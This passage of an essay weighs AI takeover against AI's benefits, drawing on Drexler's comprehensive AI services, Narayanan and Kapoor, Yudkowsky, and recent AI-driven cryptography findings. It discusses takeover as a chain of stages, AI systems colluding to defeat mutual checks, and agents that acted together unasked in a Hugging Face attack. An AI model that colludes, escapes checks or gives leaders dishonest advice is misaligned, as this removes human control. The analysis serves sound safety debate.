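| Takeover by AI alone | Most of the above, plus strategy and persuasion | No, but a group would have to act together |

Even if no single machine will ever be good at everything, that doesn't rule out anything in this table. A takeover by AI alone would be harder, though, because it would require a team of machines.

### Drexler's services

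Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the best case that the benefits of AI need less than a takeover does. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, as an alternative to Bostrom's picture of a single powerful agent. Drexler expects "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a text or designing an engine. One of these tasks is developing new services.

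Unlike the critics who deny general intelligence, Drexler expects machines to be collectively superintelligent. He writes that the "C" in his abbreviation CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, because AI research consists of human tasks, and if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too. But he denies that any of this requires an agent with goals of its own.

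Drexler uses an example from medicine. A draft paper from MIRI had described a superintelligent system whose task was to cure cancer, and which might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system. He expects some systems to model cells, others to run experiments, and others to compare research proposals or manage budgets. Doctors, patients, regulators and legislatures would oversee the work, as the law already requires in much of medicine. Developers would not have to define human welfare for any of these systems, because each system's task would be too narrow to need the definition.

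Benefits of this kind add up. If ten separate tools each have an 80% chance of producing a cure for a different disease, we can expect about eight cures, and the failures don't undo the successes. A takeover is more like a chain. If it has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, and any failure ends it, the plan works only about 11% of the time. Developing a single drug is a chain too, but researchers whose drug fails can try another.

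Resistance widens the gap between what a decisive advantage needs and what the promised benefits need. Cancers evolve resistance to drugs, but a government under attack also studies its attacker's plans and prepares for the next move, and it may have AI too.

Drexler stresses that Bostrom's "superpowers", such as hacking and strategizing, are relative. Bostrom defines a system as having one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one system can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler calls an ability that is enormous by present standards a "supercapability". A system could hack better than any human and still have no superpower if thousands of equally good systems were defending the world's computers.

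Drexler sketches how people could prepare. Before any dangerous agent exists, they would use some AI systems to invent attacks and others to invent defences, and give the defenders large advantages. They would then install the defences that worked, watch for anyone assembling the physical means for an attack, and keep enough force ready to stop it. He acknowledges that this raises hard questions, including who would run such a system and how it could be impartial.

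Drexler also mentions that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. This is true of a small one called seL4, but hospitals mostly run on ordinary software, and a proof doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. Drexler's argument shows what the world could do if it prepared, but the August letter suggests that it has prepared rather badly since 2019, and the companies and the NCSC describe a world that isn't ready.

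### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion with less faith in superhuman machines. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through society as a tool that people control. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that have made it hard to think clearly about AI. They replace intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do in a test, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it.

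A system can be very capable and have very little power. A program that designs excellent bridges can't build one unless someone gives it a budget and a construction company. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people and organisations can keep control by deciding what AI systems have access to, and that human work will increasingly consist of directing and supervising AI. The future they describe therefore includes medical progress and higher productivity, but no AI system in control.

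This distinction holds even when most forecasts about what AI can't do fail, because it concerns what people hand over to AI. But it also applies to the benefits. An AI scientist that may only answer questions has little power and will do little science, while one that can order chemicals and run a laboratory will do much more. Companies that want a tenfold speed-up have a strong reason to let it run the laboratory.

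*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the essay wrong. A more useful objection is that people may keep the formal right to decide while machines make the decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of the big decisions in running a company. Drexler had argued that leaders would have little reason to do this, because an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly even in a crisis.

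Drexler is probably right that generals and presidents rarely give up authority willingly. But a leader who always picks from a machine's list, and can't judge what is missing from it, has little control. How much this matters depends on whether the machine's advice is honest, and the idea that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't help with that.

### When many systems act as one

The argument for an asymmetry between benefits and takeover is weakest where it relies on the systems being separate. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says it matters little whether we think of a machine as one agent or a hundred, if the whole behaves as though it had a goal. Armies, for example, have conquered many countries even though hardly any soldier can fly a jet, repair a tank and decode a message.

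People do pool their abilities badly. Thousands of players teamed up against Kasparov and lost. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of speech. Programs can exchange whole files quickly, and copies of one model begin with the same knowledge, so A and C might come closer than any two people could to being a single machine that scores 9 on everything. They would still need a shared goal, either their own or their owner's.

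Drexler hopes to prevent AI systems from cooperating in a takeover by keeping them different from one another and having some check the others' work. He thinks they could secretly cooperate only under peculiar and fragile conditions. This seems a sensible precaution, and it works better with systems from different developers than with a thousand copies of one model. It also has a drawback, because the promised benefits depend on cooperation too. A system that models cells is of little use unless the one that runs experiments acts on its results. Drexler includes a service that coordinates all the others and gives the user a single point of contact, and building it would supply much of the coordination that a takeover needs.

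Drexler warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it, and says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Comprehensive services would include building dangerous agents, and he thinks someone will likely build one unless others actively prevent it. An owner who wants to get rich has an incentive to do so, because a machine that makes money by any means it can find is more useful to them than a thousand tools that each need instructions. Drexler considers such machines a particularly difficult problem.

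Part of Drexler's 2019 forecast has already proved wrong. He saw little reason for a translation system to include the ability to develop AI, and thought competition would favour specialised systems. Today's language models translate and also write programs for AI research. Drexler could fairly reply that a company can still use a general model as a service by giving it one limited job at a time. But the limit then depends on how people use the model, which they can quickly change.

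The July attack on Hugging Face is a small example of agents from one developer acting together in a way nobody had asked them to. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Drexler expected small failures to come before large ones and give people time to learn. So far they have, though people may still not learn enough.

If each of the ten stages has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has an 11% chance, which would be an appalling risk of losing control of the world. If better machines raised the chance at each stage to 98%, the plan would work 82% of the time. A machine that failed without anyone noticing could also try again. But one noticed failure could lead to a response that ended all further attempts. The chain is therefore still a good reason to think that takeover is harder than curing a disease, though it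 gives little reason to think that takeover is impossible.

Yudkowsky answers the claim that humans aren't absolutely smarter than octopuses by pointing out that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whether or not anyone calls that a gap in intelligence. The example fits the asymmetry argument as well as his own, because no individual human can make a nuclear weapon. It took a large organised group with factories, and that group faced no resistance from octopuses.

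### One ability and the world's secrets

A narrow ability can also do great harm without a takeover, and its good and bad uses may be very similar. An example came in December 2026 from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

Much of encryption relies on problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but starting with 3,233 and finding the two numbers takes longer. If the two numbers have hundreds of digits each, no published method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. A widely used system called RSA depends on this. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, so a new mathematical method could make one of them easy. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might find such a method.

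Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to it by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

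It isn't clear how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the systems affected, or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken an assumption behind them. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, had explained two days earlier that these are different, since a code can stay secure in practice after mathematicians find an assumption behind it weaker than they thought. Britain's NCSC, which learned of the discovery from the Americans, confirms that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse,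 didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

The ability involved is mathematics, and the same discovery can be a benefit or a weapon depending on who has it and how they use it. Someone protecting a bank can use it to decide which codes to replace, while a spy can use it to read the bank's messages. The companies give the defensive use as their reason for testing, because an early warning gives defenders time to act.

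There is good evidence that this can work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used a Claude model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new design for digital signatures. No system in everyday use was affected, so cryptographers could learn of the flaw before anyone depended on the design. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is replacing its old ones and the new ones that survive will deserve more confidence.

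Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, also welcomes the discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that AI can challenge old assumptions and help develop stronger ones, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, but cryptographers have long believed that a code becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks.

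Defenders still have the larger job, because they have to replace the code in every device that uses it, while an attacker needs only one weakness. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but the NCSC's deadline for moving even the most important systems is the end of 2030. Replacing a code also doesn't protect messages that somebody recorded earlier. And Green's optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems that cryptographers have identified. If it did, defenders would have nothing to move to, and strangers might no longer be able to set up a private connection online without first exchanging a secret key in some other way.

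None of this would have given Anthropic or OpenAI a decisive strategic advantage. The two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so neither had a superpower in Bostrom's sense, and other laboratories may well find them too. Being able to read secrets also isn't enough to rule. British codebreakers in the Second World War, including I. J. Good, helped convoys avoid German submarines, but Britain still needed the ships.

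If the weaknesses are serious, a government that had been the only one to find them and had kept them secret could have read its rivals' messages for years. It would have needed a machine that was better than people at only one kind of mathematics, because its own spies could have done the other work.
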